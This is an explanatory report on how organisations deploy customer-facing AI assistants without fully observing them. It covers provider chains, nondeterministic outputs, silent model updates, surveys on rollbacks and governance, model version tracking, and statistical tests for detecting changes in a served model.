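# Launching customer-facing AI without seeing how it behaves: causes, checks before launch and monitoring duties

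## What does it mean to deploy an AI system and to see how it behaves?

Banks, airlines, shops and public offices now use AI systems to answer many of the people who write to them. Most of these systems are built on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces a reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An organisation deploys such a system when it makes it available to customers under its own responsibility, and that organisation is called the deployer. The deployer usually pays for access to a model rather than training its own, often through a product built by a third company, and its customers hold it responsible for the system's replies.

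A hypothetical bank has a support assistant that handles 60,000 conversations a week. Three other companies help provide it. A developer trained the model. A host runs the model on its servers and sells access, though the developer and host are sometimes the same firm. An application vendor built the support product on the model and sells it to banks. The bank, as the deployer, supplies its documents, the connection to its customers' accounts, and its name.

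### One question, followed through the system

A bank customer writes that she has lost her wallet and wants her card frozen. Before her message reaches the model, the vendor's software puts a system prompt in front of it, a block of standing instructions that she never sees. The vendor wrote most of it, and the bank added a few lines telling the model to keep its replies short, give no investment advice and pass complaints to staff. When instructions conflict, the developer's training largely determines which ones the model follows. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Chain of Command, a ranking used to decide which instructions apply in a given situation.

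The model's training data did not contain the bank's current rules on lost cards, so the software searches the bank's document store and pastes the best-matching passages into the input. Engineers call this step retrieval. A safety filter, often a smaller model, checks the customer's incoming message and the draft reply, and blocks whatever it classes as harmful.

The host's servers then run the model on all of this text. The model can output a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request (for example, to list the customer's transactions since Monday) that the vendor's software passes to the bank's systems. The result is added to the input and the model runs again, repeating until it produces text for the customer. The trace is the stored record of the whole conversation, including prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and outputs.

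This loop can take many steps. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank help desk with 698 documents and 97 tasks, and the average task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. In one task, a customer has lost a wallet and asks the assistant to freeze a card. The policy for that card, read together with the transaction history, requires the assistant to cancel it instead. An assistant that froze the card would get the case wrong, even though the customer would probably be satisfied.

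At the invented bank, control over the layers divides like this:

| Layer | Part in the lost-card conversation | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions on tone, scope and handover to staff | Vendor, with additions from the bank |
| Document store and search | Passages on lost and stolen cards | Bank writes the documents, vendor tunes the search |
| Model | Text of the reply, requests for tools | Developer trains it, host runs it |
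| Safety filters | Pass or block the message and the reply | Host and vendor, one filter each |
| Tools | Look up transactions, freeze or cancel the card | Bank owns the systems, vendor writes the connection |

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, open with a similarly built customer service chatbot. They point out that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages, and that typically nobody can observe all of them. As *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes, customers know best what they want from the system, but they may not know about failure modes that somebody further up the chain has already identified. The EU AI Act divides the chain into providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) sets out. A bank that has an assistant built and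 launches it under its own name can be both provider and deployer.

Split visibility matters more because it isn't enough for each party to check its own component. In a hypothetical case from Neumann and Singh, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot that he is feeling overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the combination as a crisis, and a model writes a therapeutic reply based on that classification. His moment of stress ends up as a high-priority case with a formal report on file. Every component did roughly what its maker intended, and testing any one alone could easily have missed the outcome.

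### Why the same question gets different answers

Another customer who types the same words an hour later may get a different reply, even if nobody has changed the system. Part of this variation is deliberate. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick less probable tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable.

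An AI model can respond differently to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports a test in which an open model received the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

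The cause is rounding. Computers keep only so many digits, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A host processes many customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is and affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text follows from that token. Other people's traffic can therefore change the wording that a bank's customer receives. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, their improved version took 42 seconds for work that had taken 26. The host decides whether to accept the slower speed, and a bank that rents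 access has little say.

The "New York City" variation is harmless. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the effect of such variation is negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. An answer about a card's annual fee is probably stable if the input includes the right document, but a judgment about whether a customer's story amounts to fraud or an ordinary dispute with a shop may well not be.

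Shi and colleagues measured reliability over whole tasks, with simulated customers whose wording also varied. The best system completed 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt, and no system completed more than 13.4% on all four of four attempts. If every task had carried the same one-in-four chance of success, only about 0.4% would have been completed four times in a row, so the systems seem to have completed some tasks nearly every time and others only by luck. Models have improved since. At the start of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which tracks scores on a version of the same test, listed 51.3% as the best result. One success is still weak evidence that a system can reliably complete a task of the second kind. At the bank's volume, a fault as rare as those 8 completions in 1,000 would occur 480 times a week.

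People can also change how a system behaves without changing the model, by altering the prompt, the filters or the documents it is given. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, a programming assistant built on its own models. The line capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final replies at 100 unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of tests, removing prompt lines one at a time, and one of those tests showed a 3% drop for two different models. It withdrew the line four days after release. Two earlier changes to the same product, one to a default setting and one to the handling of stored reasoning, had also made results worse, and Anthropic acknowledges that it was hard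 at first to tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

The bank has less to work with, and its system's behaviour can change even when the model name stays the same. Staff might upload a new fee schedule without removing the old one, so that the search sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Or the host might tighten a filter, which then blocks messages it used to allow. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) adds tool access and routing (which model a request goes to) to these causes, and calls undisclosed changes of this kind "silent updates".

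### Knowing, observing and controlling

A bank that says it "does not know what its assistant is doing" could mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

The bank may not know before launch how the assistant will behave. Its testers tried the lost-card question in forty phrasings, but none of them let the assistant freeze three cards and then mentioned that one had turned up in a jacket pocket. Shi and colleagues script this kind of twist for their simulated customers. Without such a test, the bank won't know how the assistant responds until a real customer does the same thing.

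Once the assistant is live, the bank may be unable to see what it does. The vendor's dashboard shows the number of conversations, their average length and the customers' ratings, but the vendor keeps the traces, so the bank can't see them. For three weeks the assistant quotes last year's charge for a replacement card, and the bank finds out only from a complaint.

Or a deployer may lack control, meaning the power to change or stop the system. Suppose the bank does get the traces, and its staff notice that a filter blocks customers who describe threats from a scam caller. Because the host runs that filter, the bank can only file a request and wait, or take the whole assistant offline if someone has built a switch for that.

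A bank can have one of these without the others. If it has an off switch but no traces, it will seldom learn that it should use the switch. Even perfect traces let it do little more than document the damage if it has no say over the prompt. More testing before launch would not have caught the wrong replacement charge if the charge changed afterwards.

Evaluation before launch and monitoring after it supply most of the missing information. Evaluation means running the system on chosen inputs and grading the results before customers depend on it. Testers can pick hard cases and work out the right answers in advance, and mistakes harm nobody. Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of the system after it has gone into at least partial real use, such as a pilot with 2% of the bank's customers. This definition follows *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and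 colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST. During monitoring, the questions come from real use, and nobody has written down the right answers.

### Why every light can be green while the answer is wrong

Companies have monitored running software for decades, and the bank's engineers will have the usual tools. These track processor load, memory, network delay and the share of calls that succeed (*Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework*, 2026). Such measures work well on software that fails by crashing, stalling or returning an error code, but a language model can fail while still producing a well-written reply. If the assistant freezes a card that policy required it to cancel, the reply still arrives in two seconds, the server still returns its success code, and every tool call goes through.

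In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. In 14.5% of the serious generative AI incidents they studied closely, the service returned a result without an error, but the content was bad or a content filter had malfunctioned. Engineers or customers reported 38.3% of all generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services, and automated monitors caught the rest. Part of that gap arose because nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. But Chen and colleagues also observe that many of the monitors were adapted from ones designed for other kinds of service, and that users often identified the invalid outputs.

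*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents eight weeks of failures in a personal assistant that one person runs, with 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. In one case, a logging bug saved an error page where news items should have been. The language model downstream turned the error text into a confident report of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system delivered it as a routine digest. Every test passed. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible", meaning that an internal error produces coherent text that fits its context but is false. The reader gets a false report instead of the gap that a crash would have left.

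People discovered about 70% of the silent failures in Wu's collection by reading the output. That figure covers one system, whose operator classified the incidents, and Wu included only failures that had already slipped past the automated checks, so it cannot show how many others the checks stopped. The follow-up paper *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) gives a more persuasive reason to read outputs, which is that detecting such failures "requires reading content, not status codes".

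Newer tools log the prompts, replies and tool calls themselves, which the bank can read if its contract entitles it to the logs. Some products on the market sample and score conversations automatically, so *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* goes too far in holding that staff can find degraded answers in the logs only by going through them one by one. Still, few organisations have a reliable way to judge output quality in production beyond error rates and response times, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026). The bank can hardly read everything. At three minutes each, 60,000 conversations a week would take 3,000 hours, or full-time work for 75 people.

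## How often do organisations launch AI they cannot properly observe?

Nobody has counted how many organisations are in the invented bank's position, with a live assistant and no reliable way to judge its answers. The best available evidence comes from surveys in 2026 in which managers said whether their own companies had ever withdrawn an AI system, whether one had passed its tests and then failed a customer, and whether colleagues had skipped the approval process to meet a deadline. Their answers suggest that the problem is common, at least in large companies. But most of the questions covered related issues rather than the problem itself, and several of the firms that paid for the surveys sell a remedy.

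### Agents that companies withdrew

Sinch, which sells messaging and voice services to businesses, reports in *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) that 74% of organisations that had put an AI agent in front of customers had at some point shut one down or rolled one back to an earlier version. (An agent can take actions through tools as well as write text, as the bank's assistant can.) Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026) describes the sample as 2,527 directors, vice-presidents and top executives in ten countries, all responsible for AI communications at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. They answered in January 2026. Sinch paid for the survey, and an outside panel company recruited the respondents. The survey left out organisations with no plans to use AI with customers.

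Sinch asked whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". Of all respondents, 31% said yes because of leaked personal or customer data, 22% because of hallucination (confidently stated falsehoods) or risk to the brand, 16% because of a lack of auditability, and 4% for another governance reason. Another 24% said no, and 2% did not know. The question does not separate brief rollbacks from permanent shutdowns, so a bank that restored last week's prompt for an hour would answer yes, as would one that permanently closed its assistant after it leaked account details.

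The 74% also applies only to organisations that had launched something. Since 62% of those surveyed had an agent in production, roughly 46% of the whole sample had withdrawn one. Sinch's summaries sometimes omit that condition. *The AI Production Paradox*, its edition for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, reports that 55% of the region's organisations have an agent in production, then states that 70% of European organisations have had to roll something back. Country figures vary widely. In France 90% reported a rollback, while in the UK 38% reported none. French and British companies can buy much the same models and products, so some of that gap may come from how respondents understood the question.

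Using rollbacks to measure poor visibility has a more basic problem. An organisation can withdraw an agent only if somebody notices that it is misbehaving and has the power to stop it, so the 74% counts organisations that met both conditions at least once. The bank whose assistant quoted last year's card charge for three weeks without any staff noticing would have answered "no" during that time. The 16% about auditability, where the organisation could not work out what had gone wrong, are the answers closest to the bank's problem and make up more than a fifth of the rollbacks.

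### Why the best-governed companies report more rollbacks

Among organisations that called their guardrails "fully mature", the rollback rate was 81%. One would expect a lower rate, since guardrails are the filters, instructions and limits meant to keep an agent within bounds.

Sinch has given two conflicting explanations for the higher rollback rates among mature teams. In TechRadar's *The most advanced organizations aren’t failing less; they’re seeing failures sooner*, Sinch's product chief, Daniel Morris, argues that companies with good monitoring see failures that others miss, and he denies that higher rollback rates mean weaker performance. But a statement in Sinch's *Pilot purgatory is over* (2026) calls the same rollbacks a sign that governance isn't working, because mature teams would otherwise have fewer of them.

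Another explanation is that mature companies run more AI. Sinch's *Investing in trust isn’t enough* (2026) describes how agents, channels and compliance requirements accumulate as a programme grows. In financial services, each step up in guardrail maturity doubled the likelihood that an organisation was at the most advanced level of deployment. Very little extra exposure is needed to produce the gap in rollbacks. Suppose that every agent carries the same independent risk, and that a company with three agents has a 74% chance of at least one rollback. A company with four would then have an 83% chance, even if both governed their agents equally well.

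The results also don't show whether a company's guardrails came before or after its rollback, because Sinch asked about rollbacks at any time in the past but about guardrails as they stood in January 2026. A company that leaked customer data in 2024, rolled back its AI and spent the next year building guardrails would appear in the results as a mature organisation with a rollback.

The figures also depend on the respondent's role. In Sinch's *The visibility gap that’s dividing leaders* (2026), 78% of technical leaders reported a rollback, compared with 69% of business leaders, a wider gap than the seven points between 74% and 81%. In healthcare, 36% of top executives called their organisation's guardrails fully mature, but only 18% of directors and managers did, so the rating partly reflects how far the respondent is from the work.

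More exposure is probably the largest part of the explanation, since one additional agent is enough. Better detection probably contributes too, because the people closest to the systems report more rollbacks. The 81% is weak evidence that governance doesn't help. Testing that claim would require comparing companies that have had the same number of agents live for the same time, and counting failures independently of each company's own monitoring. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) suggests that governance does help, but its evidence also comes from companies' accounts of themselves, and EY sells advice on governance.

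Sinch's *Infrastructure is where the race gets decided* (2026) names satisfaction with communications infrastructure, which Sinch sells, as the best predictor of "AI deployment success". It measures success by respondents' confidence in their deployment, which has a correlation of 0.52 with that satisfaction. But 75% of the confident respondents had been through a rollback, almost exactly the overall rate, so confidence was not associated with fewer rollbacks in Sinch's own data.

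### Systems that passed their tests and failed a customer

In July 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat published *The agent evaluation gap*, a survey of 157 enterprises. Half had released an agent or language-model feature in the previous year that passed internal evaluation and then caused a failure customers could see, and a quarter had done so more than once. Respondents' most common complaint about their evaluations, at 29%, was that results matched real-world outcomes poorly.

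The same survey has one of the few figures on observation itself. Only about a quarter of the enterprises ran real-time quality checks on live traffic. The rest may have observed their AI in other ways. A bank that graded a sample of the previous day's conversations every morning, for example, might know its assistant better than one with a live dashboard that its staff didn't trust. But 17% had no dedicated tool for evaluation or reliability. And 66% either let changes to low-risk agents go live on automated evaluation alone or were building towards that within a year, although only 5% fully trusted automated evaluation.

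Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that 61% of organisations running pre-launch evaluations in VentureBeat's August survey had a system that passed and then failed. This does not establish a rise from the earlier 50%, because the August figure excludes organisations that run no evaluations and so cannot have had a system pass them. The samples are also small and self-selected, drawn from different VentureBeat readers and panel members each time. Even a random sample of 157 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

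Plumb gives more weight to a drop among companies that deploy autonomous agents, where the share allowing unreviewed changes or building towards them fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Because the share also fell among respondents with the final say on purchases, from 88% to 61%, she concludes that the drop reflects more than a change in who responded. That check rules out only one difference between the July and August respondents, their purchasing authority. Over the same month, the share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%. It is more likely that different kinds of companies answered than that so many adopted a product in four weeks.

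### Policies, and what happens at the deadline

In March, the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) published a poll that asked 500 leaders at US technology companies with at least 5,000 employees about the decision to launch. 85% said that their organisation puts speed to market and iteration first and manages regulatory and ethical risks as the technology evolves in real use. The other 15% chose "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment". Because that option was worded so strictly, a company that tested carefully for six weeks before launching would probably have picked speed. The poll shows which way technology companies lean when forced to choose, but little about how much testing they do.

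Executives in the same poll estimated that 52% of department-level AI projects run without formal approval or oversight. These projects include internal tools that customers don't use.

A different series of polls, which EY (2026) announced in December, found almost the opposite: senior leaders willingly accept slower rollouts and higher overhead to protect data and govern autonomous systems. Attitudes may have changed over nine months of very fast AI progress. Saying that one would accept a delay is also easier than accepting one when a launch date is already set.

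EY's September survey bears on that second situation. EY (2026) concluded that companies' processes and controls were not keeping pace with deployment. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) presents responses from 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than a billion dollars. Of these companies, 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 47% of respondents acknowledged that their company had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports the same share. This figure doesn't measure how often companies bypass governance, since a company with two hundred AI projects would count after one shortcut. The true share of companies could also be higher, because executives can only admit to shortcuts they have heard about.

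Organisations have a motive to launch AI they cannot properly observe, because governance can slow projects. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) cites a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, in which 96% of respondents said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative.

Of the companies in EY's September survey that put deployments through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and Neely adds that the reviews changed launch decisions. EY sells these reviews, and reviewers have an incentive to find problems. Still, if reviews find problems this often, launches that skipped them probably had undetected problems too.

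The share of companies with AI "governance" depends on whether a survey asks about a written policy, which may sit unused, or a team that can switch the AI off. Four more polls show how much the definition matters. ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security professionals, asked people in its field about serious incidents. Grant Thornton (2026), an accounting and advisory firm, asked about passing an independent audit. GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents* covers a poll by another consultancy, and EconoTimes covers one by EY and the research firm Oxford Economics.

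| Where the figure appears | Who answered | What they said their organisation had | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neely, on EY's September survey | 202 decision-makers, large US public companies | A formal AI governance policy | 98% |
| ISACA | Over 3,400 professionals in audit, security, privacy and related fields | An ability to investigate and explain a serious AI incident, of which they were completely or fairly confident | 43% |
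| Grant Thornton | Nearly 1,000 US business leaders | An ability to pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days, of which they were fully confident | About 22% |
| GRC Report, on Deloitte's survey | 3,235 business and IT leaders, 24 countries | A mature governance model for agents | 21% |
| EconoTimes, on EY and Oxford Economics | 1,754 business and government leaders | Monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents | 6% |

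The samples differ, so the rows do not form a scale. But those differences seem unlikely to explain a drop from 98% to 6%, so most of it must come from differences in the questions. The last row also understates how many companies can observe their agents, because the 6% excludes companies that monitor every agent but have no recovery procedure.

ISACA also asked respondents how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. 56% did not know, and 32% thought they could do it within an hour. An organisation may be able to halt its AI system even if its auditor doesn't know how quickly, since an engineer there may know how to do it. But in an emergency, that only helps if the people on duty know too.

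### A calmer picture from the people who build agents

Managers in these surveys describe haste, but *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found considerable caution among the people who build agents. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with an agent in production or in a pilot, and also ran an online survey. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied on people to check outputs. Interviewed teams often released a system to their own employees first, because mistakes there would do less harm. Agents that dealt with outsiders were especially restricted, with search limited to chosen documents, fixed sequences of actions and compulsory human approval at critical steps.

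These percentages rest on fewer answers than the size of the study suggests. The survey drew 306 valid responses, of which 86 concerned systems in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, and only 60 people answered the question about steps and 31 the question about evaluation, so the 74% represents about 23 people. A random sample of 31 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Respondents could also tick several methods, and 52% ticked an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs. The abstract describes the 74% as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but ticking it as one of several methods does not show that it was the main one.

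Pan and colleagues caution against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. They reached many respondents through their own professional networks, and companies decided whether their teams could talk to them. They also aimed to study successful systems, so a company that launched an agent carelessly and then quietly withdrew it was unlikely to be in the sample.

The caution they found may not carry over to a bank's support assistant either. Only 40% of the surveyed systems mainly served outside customers, while 52% served employees. Two thirds could take minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time for a person to look at a draft, but a customer who has lost her card expects an answer in seconds. In the simulated bank of Shi and colleagues, the average task took 9.5 tool calls, so an agent could freeze the wrong card and close the case before it reached a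 ten-step limit. ISACA's respondents, who were describing AI use in general, reported less supervision than the builders did. Only 36% of them said that people approve most AI-generated actions before execution, and 20% did not know how people oversee AI decisions at their organisation.

Builders and managers also worry about different things. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 38% ranked technical performance, including reliability, as their top priority, and 3% ranked governance first. In Sinch's survey, 37% called trust, security and governance the biggest barrier to getting results from customer-facing AI. An engineer and an executive at the same bank could sincerely give opposite accounts of its assistant.

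### What nobody has counted

Failures after launch are common among large companies that use AI with customers. Between half and three quarters of respondents reported a failure or a withdrawal, depending on the question. Incomplete observation is probably common too, since few companies check live traffic in real time or have full controls over their agents. The evidence doesn't support a single percentage for companies that launch AI they can't observe. There is hardly any evidence on small firms, because the Sinch survey and EY's March and September surveys covered only large organisations. There is also little on public bodies outside the poll by EY and Oxford Economics.

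These surveys all record managers' answers about their organisations. None reports the share of customer-facing systems whose deployer holds the traces and reads any of them. None gives a failure rate per conversation either, so a company whose agent misled one customer looks the same as one whose agent misled ten thousand.

A questionnaire also cannot count the failures that nobody noticed, which matter most for this subject. That would take an audit. Specialists could grade a random sample of 2,000 of the bank's conversations and check whether the serious errors appear in its incident log. If they found 40 serious errors and only four were in the log, the bank would be missing nine in ten. At 60,000 conversations a week, its assistant would be making about 1,200 serious errors a week. Pan and colleagues write that they are now pursuing direct audits of deployed systems.

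## Can a deployer tell which model it is running and when it changes?

A test before launch or an audit of the bank's conversations evaluates the model that wrote the replies. If the host later serves a different model, the results may no longer apply. The bank therefore needs to know which model it is using and when that changes, but often it has only the model's name. The vendor's software includes that name in each request it sends to the host's API, the interface through which programs use the model.

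The model name a deployer requests may identify a snapshot, a fixed version that customers can "pin" by requesting it by name. Or it may be an alias, which the developer moves from one version to the next. For example, OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07 is a snapshot, and gpt-5 is an alias. In 2025, aliases for Claude models usually moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*.

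Abraham and Bucknall report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A bank that tested deepseek-chat at the start and never changed its settings would have ended up running a model it had never tested. DeepSeek listed the releases in public notes, but the bank would have learned of them only if someone there was reading the notes.

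A date in the name doesn't guarantee a fixed model either. In May 2025, Google redirected requests for gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 to a newer model whose name ended in 05-06. In a thread on Google's forum, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, programmers complained that they had received no warning and that their applications had slowed down or broken. Others replied that Google's terms allowed it to change "preview" models without notice. One user found the evidence in the API's replies, where a version field named the 05-06 model although the user's application had requested 03-25. Google later redirected the 05-06 name as well, according to a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*

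A name without a date can still refer to a fixed model. Anthropic dropped dates from its model IDs with the Claude 4.6 generation, but the model behind each ID stays the same for as long as the ID exists, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*. So the bank can't recognise a snapshot from its name. It has to ask the vendor which name the vendor's software sends, check that name against the developer's documentation, and have the vendor store the version field from every reply in the traces. Some developers also offer a lookup, such as the request described in Anthropic's *Get a Model*, which returns the ID behind an alias.

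### From the model's name to its safety tests

Developers usually publish safety test results when they release a model, often in a document called a system card. To apply those results to its own assistant, the bank would need the identifier that the API returns, the same identifier in the published evaluation, and proof that both refer to the same system. Abraham and Bucknall call this connection a chain of custody. They looked for one at nine developers and found no complete chain.

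Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about matters such as version names, changelogs, retirement of old models and safety evaluations, worth up to 37 points. The mean score was 16.4 points, or 44.4%, and the range ran from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. These totals are hard to interpret, because a developer earns points for a machine-readable changelog as well as for naming the snapshot it tested. The answers to individual questions are more useful to a deployer:

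| What the developer offers | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to match an API reply to the evaluation of that system | 0 |
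| A content policy tied to a particular model version | 0 |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives detailed safety scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but doesn't link them to the dated snapshots that deployers request, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Anthropic comes closest to providing this link. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the evaluations ran on the final released snapshot. However, some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. That is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it doesn't describe the model that a deployer's customers use.

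Even if the two names matched perfectly, the bank would still be relying on the developer's word, because the developer writes both. Software customers can generally check for themselves by computing a hash, a short code that changes if anything in a file changes. The host Replicate identifies each deployment by such a hash and keeps old versions available, which Abraham and Bucknall take as evidence that a firm link is technically possible. Replicate's practice is good evidence that hosts could name their versions precisely, but customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies.

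*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes how a host could remove most of the need for that trust. The host would run the model inside a sealed area of the processor that signs every reply with a key tied to the exact model and settings. A report accompanying the signature would show any change to them. The bank can't build any of this itself. Hosts would have to invest in suitable hardware and in a system for managing the keys, which doesn't yet exist for AI at commercial scale.

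One person scored all the developers on the scorecard, and the co-author checked only whether the evidence supported those scores. A second independent rater might well have moved some totals by a few points. Both used only public documents and ordinary API access, so a large customer with a negotiated contract may get information for which the developer received no points. Meta's API was also partly closed to new users during the study. The zeros in the table are more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples, and a single one would have changed the result.

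### The same model at different hosts

The bank's vendor can often rent a model from either its developer or another host, and the choice can affect what customers see. Abraham and Bucknall note that Azure OpenAI, which Microsoft runs, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. A customer who describes a scam caller's threats might get help through one service and a refusal through the other.

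Hosts also differ in the numerical precision at which they run a model. Many use quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory and money. This can change the model's replies. Together AI discloses that it serves the open model gpt-oss-120b in a compact format called MXFP4, while Groq serves the same model without stating the format. Of the seven hosts on the scorecard, only Together AI publishes this information. Six of the seven still scored three out of four on the questions for hosts, so the scores are little help in choosing between them.

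Retirement dates also vary by host. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days. A vendor that switches hosts may gain or lose months before it has to replace a model. Anthropic advises companies that run Claude Code through an outside host to pin the model version before giving the tool to users. Otherwise the alias may move to a new model that the company's account hasn't enabled, and the tool will stop working without warning.

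### Terms that restrict testing

If developers and hosts don't prove which model they serve, customers could try to find out by testing it. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the terms of service of six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, which means running standard tests and comparing the results. Only Cohere explicitly forbids using its service for benchmarking. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) forbid certain uses connected with competing products, and a developer could plausibly stretch those terms to cover benchmarking.

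In the one case of enforcement between large rivals, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025 under a clause of this kind, and press reports named benchmarking among its concerns. A bank that reruns fifty questions about lost cards is not building a competing model, so the broader clauses probably don't apply to it. They are a greater threat to the independent researchers whose published comparisons the bank might otherwise rely on. Cohere had the highest percentage score of any developer on the scorecard, so good documentation doesn't imply that a company welcomes outside checks.

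### Six weeks of faults with no new model

Behaviour can also change when nobody intended to change the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in August and September 2025. From 5 August, Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the fault affected the same people repeatedly.

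In late August, a faulty setting on another group of servers made the model occasionally pick tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English reply. Around the same time, new code exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. As a result, software meant to find the most probable next tokens quickly returned completely wrong ones for some batch sizes, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

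Anthropic's documentation described snapshots with the same date as fixed and identical on all platforms. That may have been true of the models, but customers' experience depended on the host. The routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, and it stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults didn't affect outside hosts.

Users noticed the decline in quality before Anthropic's tests detected it. Anthropic says that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems occurred. It published the full explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025). Anthropic has since committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.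 But it needed weeks to find these faults even with full access to its own servers, so a bank that waits for an announcement could serve a degraded assistant for just as long.

### Detecting a change from outside

A deployer can look for changes without the developer's help by repeatedly sending the same prompts. Comparing one old reply with one new reply proves little, because even an unchanged model's replies vary. The usual solution is to collect many replies from each period and use a two-sample test to check whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

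Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built such a test for hosts that serve open models, whose weights (the numbers that define a trained model) anyone can download. They sent a set of 25 prompts to a host and to their own reference copy, collecting an average of ten replies per prompt from each. For any two replies to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. They then averaged these counts over pairs of replies and computed:

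difference = similarity within the reference set + similarity within the host's set − 2 × similarity between the sets

If both sets of replies come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. To judge whether a larger result could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and count how often a random split gives a result at least as large.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a real alteration about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 endpoints (each one host's offering of one model) for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as a completely different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All the endpoints hosted by Together AI passed. Gao's co-author Liang co-founded that company, as the paper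 discloses.

With a closed model, the bank has no reference copy, so it can only compare the model's current replies with earlier ones. It must save a good set of replies at launch because it can't collect them later.

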